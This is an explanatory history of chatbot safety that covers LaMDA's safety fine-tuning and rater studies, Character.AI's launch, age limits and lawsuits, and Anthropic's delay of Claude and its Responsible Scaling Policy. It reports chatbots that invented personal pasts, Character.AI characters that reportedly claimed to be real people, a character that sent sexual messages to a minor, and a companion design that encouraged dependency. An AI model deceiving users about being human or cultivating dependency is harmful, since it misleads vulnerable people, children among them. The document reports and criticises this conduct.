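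The team also used the grading to improve the model's responses. It had the model score 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the original training text, kept the 800,000 it rated safe and of good quality, and fine-tuned the model on those. LaMDA therefore produced fewer bad candidate responses, and it would have kept some of its safety without the filter.

Another round of fine-tuning targeted false statements by teaching LaMDA to send queries to a search system, a calculator and a translator before answering. In one example, LaMDA first drafted a claim that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Joan Miró, who was famous decades before her first solo exhibition. The search results did not support this, and the final answer mentioned her training in Japanese flower arrangement instead. After this fine-tuning, known sources supported 73.2% of the answers that made claims about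 the outside world.

### Results on provocative questions

The team tested safety on 1,458 turns from adversarial conversations that it had kept out of training. Crowdworkers rated the new answers the same way as before.

| Version of the model | 2 billion parameters | 8 billion | 137 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 84.8% safe | 87.5% | 88.0% |
| After fine-tuning for quality and safety | – | – | 94.6% |
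| Final LaMDA, which also looks up facts | 93.8% | 93.5% | 95.2% |

Making LaMDA almost 70 times larger raised its safety score by only about three percentage points. The team had expected little from size alone, because a model that predicts the next word learns from unsafe text as readily as from safe text. Fine-tuning helped far more, making the smallest model safer than the largest one without it. In the largest model, it cut unsafe answers from 12% to 4.8% of the 1,458 answers.

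Fine-tuning also needed little computing power. The original training of the largest model used 1,024 chips for almost 58 days, while fine-tuning used 64 chips for 36 hours. Human labelling was harder, and the team called it expensive, slow and complex. Still, the labelled data was less than 0.001% of the size of the original training data. A start-up that could afford to train a large chatbot could probably have afforded this kind of safety work too.

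The team also asked crowdworkers to write safe answers to a sample of the same questions, and found that its models were "still far from" the crowdworkers' performance. The crowdworkers had little training and no special incentive to write well, so this was not an especially high standard.

In its blog post about the paper, Google pointed out that the safety test was especially difficult by design, and most people don't usually try to provoke a chatbot. The 4.8% therefore doesn't estimate how often LaMDA would give unsafe answers in ordinary use. But if each of Google Assistant's 500 million monthly users had sent LaMDA one provocative message, a 4.8% failure rate would have meant 24 million unsafe answers. Google called its safety score "very early work" in the same post.

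Some answers can also get worse even when the average improves. When a user wrote about feeling depressed and asked what to do, the model without fine-tuning suggested a walk or a book, then calling a friend, and finally seeing a psychiatrist. The fine-tuned model recommended a stand-up comedy show, which it said would make the user laugh and "forget about it". The team included both answers in its examples of the effects of safety fine-tuning, and conceded that some of LaMDA's answers were still problematic.

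### Whether the raters were right

The safety score depends on the judgement of crowdworkers, and the team admitted that it had made only limited efforts to compare crowdworkers with experts and had not studied how crowdworkers disagreed with each other. Some of the same researchers later did both. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 104 people from a range of ethnic and age groups rate 350 of the adversarial conversations, which Google's in-house safety experts also rated. The experts disagreed with the majority of the crowd on 34% of the conversations. In 30%, the expert found the conversation unsafe and the crowd found it safe, and in 4% the reverse happened.

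If the crowdworkers who rated LaMDA were as lenient as those in the study by Aroyo and colleagues, experts would have scored the chatbot below 95.2%. The size of the difference is unclear because Aroyo and colleagues deliberately included about as many unsafe conversations as safe ones, which makes disagreement more likely than in the original test. De Freitas and Shazeer could not have known this result when they left Google, but they had co-written a paper that identified the gap.

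The LaMDA team listed other weaknesses in the score. The score combined every rule into one number, so a mildly rude remark and instructions for self-harm each counted as one unsafe answer. The rules reflected American society, and the team warned that they might not suit other countries. Most participants in the adversarial conversations found common faults but missed rare ones, some of which could have severe consequences. The missed faults strengthen the case for letting outside researchers test LaMDA, as De Freitas and Shazeer had asked.

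### Harm that no single answer reveals

For a companion chatbot, the most important gap is long-term harm, which the LaMDA paper covers in one sentence. De Freitas, Shazeer and their co-authors wrote that their approach did not capture "delayed undesirable impacts in the long term", such as a user developing a dependency relation. They cited *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a 1976 book by computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, so the worry was decades old.

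The gap exists because raters judged one answer at a time. They saw the earlier turns of each conversation, but the conversations lasted ten exchanges at most. If a chatbot told a lonely user every evening for six months that it cared about them, each message would comply with all of Google's rules, but the user might still stop seeing friends.

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a later paper on companion chatbots, found this pattern. One participant returned repeatedly to an AI companion with personal troubles, and another was sad to be confiding in an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". One chatbot's expressions of care may have reinforced a user's reliance on it, although most people would hope to hear caring words.

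Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, followed users of Character.AI for about a year, starting with 1,182 people, of whom 439 answered the second survey. Those who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and sustained use was associated with lower well-being, mainly because heavier users spent less time with other people in person. The effects were tiny. A person one standard deviation above the average in intensity at the start had well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower through this route. Most of the original group dropped out, and unhappy people may simply turn to chatbots more, so the study does not prove that the chatbots caused the harm, but it shows how long researchers must follow users to detect such an effect.

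Developers now test for some of this. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) introduced a set of questions on emotional reliance, which OpenAI uses to check whether ChatGPT breaks the company's rules about unhealthy attachment. Google's 2022 list had no such rule. But the test covers only what the chatbot writes, so a chatbot could pass it while some of its users grew dependent.

### A character made from one greeting

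LaMDA could also play a role, such as Mount Everest. The team set this up by placing a single message at the start of the conversation: "Hi, I'm Mount Everest. What would you like to know about me?" Crowdworkers then chatted with LaMDA, and others judged that 91% of its answers fitted the role. It sometimes referred to Everest in the third person, probably because its training text came from people speaking as themselves.

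Even without fine-tuning, the model stayed in character 85% of the time, but it was much less helpful. Raters found 65% of LaMDA's answers as Everest helpful, compared with 18% of the untuned model's. The untuned model once refused to give its height and told the user "You are probably not worthy of such information yet." The team measured consistency and helpfulness in these trials but did not report a separate safety score for LaMDA in character. Such a score matters more for a character that plays a boyfriend or a therapist than for one that teaches geography, and anyone could create such a character by typing a greeting.

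Fine-tuning did not stop LaMDA from responding as if it were a person. When asked whether it had ever bullied anyone, the fine-tuned model gave a reply about insulting a girl's hair in first grade, with an apology to her by name. When asked who was the most beautiful person, it named its father. The fact-checking method did not catch such inventions because the team had exempted claims LaMDA made while improvising a persona, such as having baked three cakes last week.

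More recent models have the same tendency. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) had a program play the user in 960 conversations with each of four chatbots, and looked for 14 kinds of human-like behaviour, such as expressing empathy or claiming a personal history. All four chatbots behaved similarly, and showed these behaviours most in conversations about friendship. For most of the behaviours, more than half of the first appearances came after the opening exchange, so a test that stops at one reply would miss them. Meredith Ringel Morris, one of LaMDA's authors, worked on this study.

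In 2022, the LaMDA team wrote that people extend social expectations to machines that behave like humans, and confide in chatbots that seem to confide in them. It warned that some users might not realise they were talking to software, and that chatbots could deceive or manipulate people whether or not anyone intended it. It also warned that malicious users could use chatbots to imitate a particular person's way of talking, to damage that person's reputation or spread misinformation. The team offered no remedy for these risks and called for more research.

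Two families later sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over alleged harm to their children. Their *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas’ Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024) cites the passage about confidences as an early warning. Character.AI opened to the public eight months after the LaMDA paper came out, and its characters then included imitations of Elon Musk and Donald Trump.

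## Character.AI opens its chatbots to everyone, 2021 to 2023

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google in late 2021, although Sundar Pichai had asked them to stay. They told colleagues they were frustrated that they couldn't release their chatbot to the public, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Fox Business. That November they incorporated Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI.

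De Freitas had been working towards such a program for years. In 2015, as a Microsoft engineer, he read a Google paper about a program that learned to converse from film dialogue, according to a January 2023 New York Times article reprinted by Jordan News as *Why AI will get even better at conversation*. He moved to Google in 2017 and built Meena in the time Google lets employees spend on their own ideas, borrowing computing credits from other engineers to train it.

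Character.AI opened a public test version on 16 September 2022, according to Know Your Meme. Google had opened its far more restricted AI Test Kitchen three weeks earlier. On Character.AI, anyone who registered could talk to any public character about almost anything. ChatGPT did not appear until late November, so the founders were not reacting to its success. The best-known precedents were discouraging, since users had quickly manipulated Microsoft's Tay and Facebook's BlenderBot chatbots into making offensive remarks.

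### The reasons the founders gave

Shazeer gave his fullest account of leaving Google in a conversation with Sarah Wang of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In the edited transcript, *Universally Accessible Intelligence* (Shazeer and Wang, 2023), he says there was "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun", so he and De Freitas decided to start a company and "maximally accelerate".

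Jeff Dean had also named reputation as a reason for Google's slowness, but Shazeer left out the other reason that Google's executives reportedly gave, that the chatbot fell short of the company's standards for safety and fairness. If he believed that Google was mainly protecting its reputation, a start-up with no reputation to protect had little reason to copy its caution. In a fuller transcript of the same conversation, a16z's *Universally Accessible Intelligence with Character.ai's Noam Shazeer* (2023), he says that Google forcibly renamed Meena "over some sort of social justice thing", which suggests some impatience with Google's sensitivities. The edited version omits this remark.

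Shazeer also wanted to move quickly so that he could build larger models. He thought AI would improve most if somebody spent a billion dollars training a model instead of a million, and that investors would fund this only after seeing a very valuable use. He saw conversation as a good candidate because he considered it the world's favourite pastime.

The founders spoke of loneliness from the beginning. In an October 2022 interview with The Washington Post, reprinted in The Spokesman-Review, Shazeer said that millions of people were "feeling isolated or lonely or need someone to talk to". A chatbot might well comfort some of these people, but they are also probably the most likely to develop the dependency that the LaMDA paper had mentioned nine months earlier.

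### The remark about solving all the problems

Shazeer's most quoted remark comes from the same conversation with Wang, which Andreessen Horowitz published on 25 September 2023. He said that he wanted to advance the technology quickly, "not in 5 years when we solve all the problems". He made the remark about two years after leaving Google and a year after Character.AI opened. Megan Garcia, the mother of a 14-year-old user who died, later sued. In *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship*, Garcia (2024) cites the recording for Shazeer's wish to "maximally accelerate", but wrongly places it before his departure from Google. This makes a later explanation sound like a plan he announced while still at Google.

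Shazeer's remark about five years is somewhat less reckless in the fuller transcript, where he was explaining why he had chosen to build AI friends rather than, say, doctors. A company launching an AI doctor would have to be very careful about false information, he said, but "friends you can do really fast", because a friend is entertainment and making things up is a feature. He was thinking mostly about inaccuracy, which does less damage in a story than in a medical diagnosis.

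Even so, he was defending a release made before the known problems had been solved, and he did not mention dependency as one of them. When Wang said that users spent an average of two hours a day on the service, he answered that there were billions of lonely people and called this "a very, very cool problem". Wang's firm had invested in Character.AI and she had joined its board, so he may have spoken more loosely to her than he would have to a reporter.

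### What users could do

To make a character, a user filled in a name, a picture, a short description and a greeting, and could add sample dialogue. Google's researchers had used much the same method to make LaMDA respond as Mount Everest, with a single greeting. The same language model generated every character's replies. Early users could talk to imitations of Donald Trump, Elon Musk, Albert Einstein and Sherlock Holmes, or play text adventures. Some users made chatbots of dead relatives. Popular characters included Xi Jinping and a spaceship's computer. Shazeer said he loved presenting language models "in a very raw form".

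Therapist characters soon attracted a large audience. By early July 2023, a character called Psychologist, with a stock photograph of a smiling therapist, had received 30 million messages, according to *One of the weirdest AI unicorns worth $1 billion* (Metz, 2023). It opened with "Hello, I'm a Psychologist. What brings you here today?" Stephen Ilardi, a clinical psychologist at the University of Kansas, found this worrying. He said a psychologist is a trained professional who helps people manage mental illness, and "this thing almost certainly is not that".

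In December 2021, DeepMind's researchers had imagined almost the same case, in which a chatbot told an anxious user that it was a qualified therapist. Google's safety rules for LaMDA also prohibited medical advice. Shazeer's distinction between friends and doctors does not hold here, because Character.AI held a character with a medical title to the standards of entertainment.

### Moderation at launch and soon after

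Character.AI displayed the warning "Remember: Everything Characters say is made up!" above every chat and an "AI" button beside each character's name. The company's apparent work on racial bias before the launch annoyed some early users, one of whom complained of "techno-globalist feel-good doublespeak".

By the time reporters looked at the site, users had made a Hitler character and the company had removed it. When a reporter asked whether Character.AI was restricting such creations, Shazeer said the company was working on it. Character.AI had shown caution before release in its work on bias, but it dealt with the Hitler character only after users had made it. Shazeer also argued that unpleasant characters could be useful, such as a suicidal one for training therapists or a terrorist for training hostage negotiators. The company's list of suggested uses did not include such training.

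Character.AI prohibited pornography and filtered sexual content. After the launch period, a spokesperson told 404 Media that pornographic content "won't be supported at any point in the future". These limits probably lost the company some users, so they are better evidence of restraint than the disclaimer, which required almost no sacrifice. The filter did not catch everything, and Garcia's complaint reproduces sexual messages that characters sent to her son in 2023 or early 2024.

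How much safety fine-tuning the company did before September 2022 is unclear. Shazeer said only that the training data was publicly available and came "from a bunch of places." Computing costs were not a major obstacle. He said the model Character.AI was running in 2023 had cost about $2 million in computing to train. Google's fine-tuning of LaMDA took less than 0.2% of the computing time used for the original training, and the same share of $2 million is a little over $3,000. Paying people to label thousands of answers would have cost far more, but the founders had seen Google do it and knew how it worked.

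### Minimum ages and app-store ratings

Character.AI was only a website when it opened in September 2022, so it had no app-store rating. Its first iPhone and Android apps came out in May 2023, according to The Star's *Chatbot startup Character.AI rolls out first mobile apps* (2023). Accounts that give the service a 12+ rating from its launch therefore date the rating about eight months too early.

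| Date | Age limit or rating |
|---|---|
| September 2022 | Website only, so no app-store rating |
| From May 2023 | Apple's store: 12+ |
| About July 2024 | Apple's store: 17+ |
| By 25 November 2025 | No open-ended chats for anyone under 18 |
| 2026 | Terms of service: 13, or 16 in the European Economic Area and the UK; Google's store: "Teen" |

A parent whose son downloaded the app in 2023 testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that it was rated 12+. Garcia's complaint gives the same rating and dates the change to 17+ at around July 2024, based partly on reviews by teenagers who complained of losing access. Fortune (2025) reports that Character.AI later banned open-ended chats for minors.

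The minimum age in the terms is harder to date. ConductAtlas reproduces the 2026 wording, which bars children under 13, and eSafety, the Australian online safety regulator, also lists 13 as the company's minimum, but neither source shows what the terms said in 2022. If the minimum was already 13 in 2023, Apple's rating let 12-year-olds download an app that the company's terms barred them from using. Apple had no 13+ category at the time, and the next rating up was 17+.

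The minimum age depended on users telling the truth, and Android Authority points out that it is difficult for the company to catch children who lie. Garcia alleges that the company put no real barrier in front of minors while her son was using the service. The company also allowed teenagers to join from age 13, and Metz reports that most users were young. Google's tests of LaMDA had apparently included nobody under 18.

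### Funding and use in 2023

In March 2023 Andreessen Horowitz led a $150 million investment that valued Character.AI at $1 billion, though the company had no revenue. Two months later Character.AI introduced a $10 monthly subscription that let users skip waiting rooms and get faster replies.

In *Investing in Character.AI*, Wang (2023) announced the investment and wrote that millions of users spent an average of two hours a day on the service and had created 2.7 million characters in five months. These are an investor's figures, and she did not say whether the average included registered users who rarely came back. In May the company reported almost 200 million visits a month and more than 10 million characters. By September users had sent more than 20 billion messages.

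Two hours a day is far more than Google had tested, since conversations in LaMDA's safety trials lasted ten exchanges at most. The figure doesn't prove that users were dependent, because plenty of people play video games for as long without harm. Wang presented it as a reason to invest. She praised a "conversational empathy" that held people's attention, and expected AI companions to be used in education, mental health and romantic relationships. Character.AI also used people's conversations to train and improve its model, so it would have lost both money and data by discouraging heavy use.

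### What Character.AI kept from the LaMDA paper

The LaMDA paper is the best available record of what the founders knew before they launched. The table compares the main risks the paper describes with Character.AI's product in its first year.

| Risk, and Google's response to it | Character.AI, September 2022 to September 2023 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and hate speech: rules, labelled examples and a filter | Worked on racial bias before launch; removed a Hitler character afterwards | Kept |
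| Sexual content: prohibited by the rules | Prohibited pornography and filtered sexual content, imperfectly | Kept |
| False statements: trained LaMDA to look up facts | Told users that everything was made up | Changed |
| Treating software as a person: a warning, but no remedy | Added a disclaimer and an "AI" button to characters designed to seem human | Changed |
| Rare but severe faults: called for wider testing | Opened to everyone and dealt with some faults as they appeared | Changed |
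| Medical advice: prohibited by the rules | Hosted a Psychologist character that received 30 million messages | Dropped |
| Imitation of real people: a warning, but no remedy | Let any user create an imitation; removed some pictures on request | Dropped |
| Dependency: a warning that the safety tests could not detect it | Offered companionship to lonely people, with no known safeguard against dependency | Dropped |

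Google had no remedy for imitation or dependency either, so some of these verdicts may seem harsh. But Google had not released LaMDA to the public, so it could leave these problems unsolved without exposing many people to them. Character.AI needed some answer to them once it opened the same kind of system to everyone.

The protections that Character.AI kept were mostly against offensive answers, such as racist or pornographic ones, that could produce embarrassing screenshots. The founders therefore still faced some brand risk after leaving Google. They dropped the protections concerning what users come to believe about a character or want from it. A strict rule against therapist characters or long, intimate conversations would have removed much of what people came for.

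### Whether a fiction label protects users

Shazeer argued that calling the chatbots characters protected users from some of the risks. De Freitas compared the disclaimer to a notice that a film is based on real events, which leads the audience to expect departures from the truth. He said people could then enjoy the chatbots without being "too afraid" of the downsides.

The label is a reasonable protection against false statements. A user who asks the Trump character about voter fraud is less likely to repeat the answer as Trump's own view if they know it is invented. People have long enjoyed made-up conversations between real and imaginary figures. Mike Ananny, a communication professor at the University of Southern California, compared Character.AI to fan fiction and thought that whether the speakers were real "kind of doesn't matter".

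By the founders' own published account, a label telling users that they were talking to software would not have been enough to prevent anthropomorphism. The LaMDA paper, which they co-wrote, had warned that knowing this does not stop people from treating a program as a person.

The characters could also contradict the label. Garcia alleges in the lawsuit that many of them, if not most, insisted they were real people when users asked. Her claim fits the way such a system works, because a model instructed to play a psychologist will tend to answer as a psychologist would, even when someone asks whether it is human. The user then sees a fluent, personal reply that contradicts the fixed line of text at the top of the screen.

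In both transcripts, Shazeer also endorsed a comparison between an AI friend and a comic book, though the transcripts differ on whether he or Wang raised it. Moments earlier he had described ordinary entertainment as "imaginary friends that don't know you exist". Character.AI was selling friends that replied to users, and he hoped that they would one day know "a billion things about you". Unlike a comic book, these chatbots could give users bad advice about problems they had just described.

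The founders promoted the service as more than fiction. They told The Washington Post about a user who had got through emotional struggles with a chatbot's help. In December 2022 the company promised "mentorship, support and social connection" on its blog, and a month later Shazeer recommended the technology for emotional support. If a fictional character can comfort someone, it can also hurt them, and a notice that its words are made up does little to prevent that.

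### The statement to 60 Minutes

In December 2025 the American television programme *60 Minutes* reported on families who blamed Character.AI for harm to their children. In the written version, CBS News' *A mom thought her daughter was texting friends before her suicide*, a former Google employee familiar with the company's Responsible AI team said Shazeer and De Freitas had known their initial chatbot technology was potentially dangerous. The programme's caption, which Gondola reproduces, says they knew before Character.AI launched and quotes a former Google employee as saying "This is the harm we were trying to prevent."

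CBS News does not name this person or describe any warning, meeting or document. The statement came three years after the launch, when the harm was already public, and "initial chatbot technology" may refer to Meena or LaMDA rather than to the model that Character.AI built. The statement adds little about what the founders knew beyond what is in the LaMDA paper, which they co-wrote. The second remark is more informative. If it is accurate, at least some of the Google staff who opposed a release were concerned about harm to users, not just the brand.

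Character.AI declined an interview and said in a statement that it had "always prioritized safety for all users". Google said Character.AI was a separate company that designed and managed its own models. Neither company addressed in its reply what the two founders had known, and CBS News quotes no answer from either man.

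## Anthropic withholds Claude in 2022 and later releases it under written rules

When Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022, Anthropic already had a chatbot, Claude, but was withholding it. Both companies were less than two years old, and neither had a search engine or an advertising business to protect. Some of Anthropic's founders had worked at Google, but most of what they knew about limiting a release came from OpenAI.

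### Google Brain, OpenAI and GPT-2

Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Tom Brown had all worked at Google Brain. In 2016 Amodei and Olah published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with four co-authors from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper deals with accidents, in which a system does harm because its designers gave it the wrong goal or trained it badly. For example, a cleaning robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room, or switch off its camera if it earns a reward whenever it sees no mess. The paper proposes ways to study such faults but does not discuss when a company should hold back a finished system.

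In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he began working on the risks of AI in 2016, though he left Google before it had a chatbot to withhold.

Several of Anthropic's founders were working at OpenAI when it limited the release of GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because people might use it to produce fake news or spam, or to impersonate others. It released the smaller versions first, and the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Amodei co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, and Jack Clark, another future founder of Anthropic, helped write OpenAI's report on the release.

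Two young researchers had built their own model of about the same size by August, so withholding GPT-2 could have gained only a few months. Some scientists also accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention, and critics later made much the same accusation against Anthropic.

Amodei became OpenAI's vice-president for research and grew worried that commercial incentives could undermine safety. OpenAI had recently signed a $1 billion deal with Microsoft. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for Time, reports that Amodei distrusted OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, according to one person who spoke to him at the time. Amodei and six senior colleagues resigned in late 2020, and seven more OpenAI employees soon joined them at Anthropic.

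### The decision to hold Claude

According to Perrigo, Anthropic had about 50 employees in the summer of 2022, when it finished training a chatbot far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. Amodei knew that releasing it could bring the company fame and money, but he decided to keep testing it internally. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

In a March 2023 essay, Anthropic says it trained Claude a little earlier, in the spring of 2022. Both dates may be right, since Anthropic could have finished a first version in spring and still been improving it in summer. The essay also describes the decision less dramatically, as a choice to use Claude for safety research rather than offer it to the public.

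Amodei gave his reasons again on a podcast in February 2026. He said Anthropic had worried that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely, NDTV reports. Once another company had released a chatbot, Anthropic considered the race already under way and felt free to release its own. Claude came out in March 2023, the same month as OpenAI's more powerful GPT-4. In an essay that month, Anthropic gave a compatible reason, writing that the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed.

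Amodei thinks the world "probably" gained a few months from the delay. This assumes Claude would have caused as much excitement in the summer as ChatGPT did in November. Character.AI released a capable chatbot to the public in September without starting a race among the large companies, so a release by a little-known start-up might have had less effect than Amodei feared. But Character.AI offered entertainment, and a general assistant that could write essays and code would have worried Google more.

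The cost of the decision is also uncertain. Perrigo writes that it probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, but he does not show how he reached that figure. Amodei called it "very commercially expensive" and said that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI. He knew he was risking a good opportunity, but he could not have known that it was worth billions, because nobody knew in the summer of 2022 how large the market for chatbots would be.

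Anthropic was also in a better position to wait than most start-ups. Sam Bankman-Fried had invested $500 million in it through his cryptocurrency firm FTX, and several other early backers belonged to effective altruism, a movement that has long taken catastrophic risks from AI seriously. Such investors were less likely than most to demand a product quickly. A company of 50 people might also have struggled to run a service for millions of users. These circumstances made caution easier, but they do not explain why Anthropic would give up a head start over OpenAI.

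### Fear of a race compared with fear of harm

Google held back its chatbots mainly because it feared they might say things that harmed users or its own reputation. Amodei worried more about how other companies would react to a release. Preventing offensive answers would address Google's stated worry but not Amodei's, since a polite and useful chatbot might start a fiercer race than a rude one.

Amodei compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game theory example in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. The table applies it to two AI companies, using invented numbers. The first number in each pair is company A's payoff.

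| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A releases | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B waits, A earns 5 by releasing and 3 by waiting. If B releases, A earns 1 by releasing and 0 by waiting. A therefore does better by releasing in either case, and the same is true of B. Both release and earn 1 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had waited.

In late 2022 Anthropic waited while a rival released its chatbot, and in March 2023 Anthropic released one too. This was sensible by the logic of the game, because waiting alone no longer prevented anything. But by the same logic, a company can release as soon as a rival does, even if nobody has made the chatbot safer in the meantime. Amodei told Time that he wanted to change the incentives so that the dilemma would disappear. He also said the decision to wait was probably right, "but it's not totally clear-cut".

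Little evidence for this motive dates from 2022 itself. Google gave its reason for withholding Meena almost three years before ChatGPT, whereas Anthropic's public explanations all date from after the race had begun. The best support comes from Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, who later recalled a long conversation with Amodei in late October 2022, about a month before ChatGPT. Branwen understood that Anthropic would build models as good as anyone's for research, but would not release one better than those already public until a competitor had done so. If he remembers correctly, Amodei was worried about a race before he had any need to explain why a competitor had released a chatbot first.

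### Whether news of Claude hastened ChatGPT

An unreleased chatbot can still lead competitors to release their own sooner if they hear about it. Former OpenAI employees told The Atlantic in 2023 that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot had spread inside OpenAI in 2022, and that OpenAI's leaders gave staff a few weeks that November to launch a chatbot. Some people who follow Anthropic closely suspect that someone at OpenAI saw Claude or heard how good it was. One of them put the probability at only about 30% that an impressive demonstration of Claude was a substantial reason for ChatGPT's development.

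The rumours are consistent with OpenAI's hurry, and the two companies had a personal rivalry because Anthropic had split from OpenAI. But OpenAI already had the underlying language model and had been improving it for its own reasons. It might also have feared Google, which had shown LaMDA in public in 2021. The rumours could plausibly have moved the launch forward by weeks or months, but they are unlikely to be why OpenAI built ChatGPT.

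Anthropic's defenders answer that OpenAI alone decided to release ChatGPT. They add that a company speeds up its rivals least by building nothing, somewhat more by building in secret, more again if word gets out, and most by launching a product with great publicity, so Anthropic deserves credit for stopping short of a launch. This argument is fair as far as it goes, but it also implies that Amodei's "few months" should be reduced by however much the rumours hurried OpenAI. Nobody knows how much that was, and it could conceivably cancel the gain.

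### Whether Anthropic promised not to lead

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and one of Anthropic's first investors, shared Branwen's impression that Anthropic would stay behind the best public models, and he took this to be a firm policy. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, which Perrigo describes as the most capable AI system available to the public at the time, by some measures. Critics accused the company of breaking a promise.

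Some Anthropic employees replied that it had never been an explicit commitment, only the company's working strategy for a time. One researcher who joined in 2023 said he had often talked to senior staff before then and had never heard of such a promise. He said people at Anthropic had expressed a general view about strategy, that they wanted to think carefully about when to release models. Others insist the idea was widespread among staff in 2022.

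Neither Branwen nor Moskovitz relied on a written promise. Anthropic wrote in a March 2023 essay that it must avoid accelerating the deployment of dangerous technology, but also that safety researchers cannot work with models far behind the best. These statements commit it to very little. Still, two well-informed people got the same specific belief from Anthropic, which makes a simple misunderstanding less likely. Amodei probably described his plans in terms that sounded more binding than he intended, or changed his mind without telling the people who had relied on them. Either way, the impression helped Anthropic by making it more attractive to investors and employees who feared a race.

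### How the Responsible Scaling Policy works

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy is voluntary and deals with catastrophic risks, such as an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon. Its original form worked through conditional, or "if-then", commitments:

1. Anthropic tests its models at regular intervals for dangerous abilities.
2. It compares the results with a threshold set in advance, such as the ability to give serious help to someone making a biological weapon.
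3. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must apply a stricter set of protections against misuse and against theft of the model's weights.
4. If those protections are not ready, it must stop.

The fourth step gave the policy its force. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

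The company called each set of protections an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly blank, because it did not yet know what protections more powerful models would need. It activated ASL-3 for some models in May 2025. ASL-3 protections include classifiers, separate programs that scan users' questions and the model's answers and block material that could help with chemical or biological weapons.

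In announcing a new version of the rules, Anthropic (2026) credits them with pushing staff to build better classifiers. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the first version, which is some evidence for what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's safety measures. He says that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice.

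After the first year, Anthropic also acknowledged that it had finished one round of tests three days late and left some basic techniques out of others, so those tests might have underestimated what its models could do. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

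Critics object to this habit of changing the rules. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees. The company recorded both changes and its reasons for them. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that misuse by many ordinary users was the larger danger at that level. This may be correct, but a standard constrains Anthropic less if the company can amend it just before applying it.

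The Responsible Scaling Policy also has little to do with the dangers that Google had feared. It does not cover racist answers, false statements or lonely users who come to depend on a chatbot, though Anthropic's usage rules deal with some of these. A company could follow every version of the policy and still launch a service like Character.AI. By one account, Anthropic decided early on to build tools for work rather than entertainment products, which might be addictive. That decision did more than the policy to keep Anthropic away from Character.AI's problems.

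### What the 2026 rewrite changed

Anthropic replaced most of the policy on 24 February 2026. One of the three reasons it gave was that its tests could no longer determine whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not show that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

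The political climate had also turned against regulation, so governments were not going to impose the same rules on everyone. And a single company might be unable to achieve the highest levels of protection. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND says that security strong enough to stop the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

The old policy committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever other companies did. The new one separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still in force in early December 2026, that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace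 and the world may become less safe.

The policy still requires a delay in some circumstances, all of which depend on competitors. Most apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross a threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
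| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a clearly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor is close behind and has weak protections | No required delay |

The fourth row follows from the lack of any commitment for that case, which is the one that people who fear a race worry about most. Anthropic says it remains free to pause in any situation and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer, but a promise to consider pausing is much weaker than its original promise to stop.

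This reasoning closely resembles Anthropic's in 2022, when it held Claude back while it believed nobody else had started the race, and released it once OpenAI had. The new policy makes that judgement a rule. It is arguably more honest than the old one, because Anthropic now tells the public that it expects to continue if its rivals do. But Anthropic made the change before reaching the levels at which the old promise might have become very hard to keep, so nobody will find out whether Anthropic would have done so.

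The rewrite also added a requirement that Anthropic publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining how dangerous its models are and whether their benefits justify the risk. If the company justifies going ahead largely because competitors pose similar risks anyway, the report needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some of the company's directors. Otherwise, the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy decide. An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

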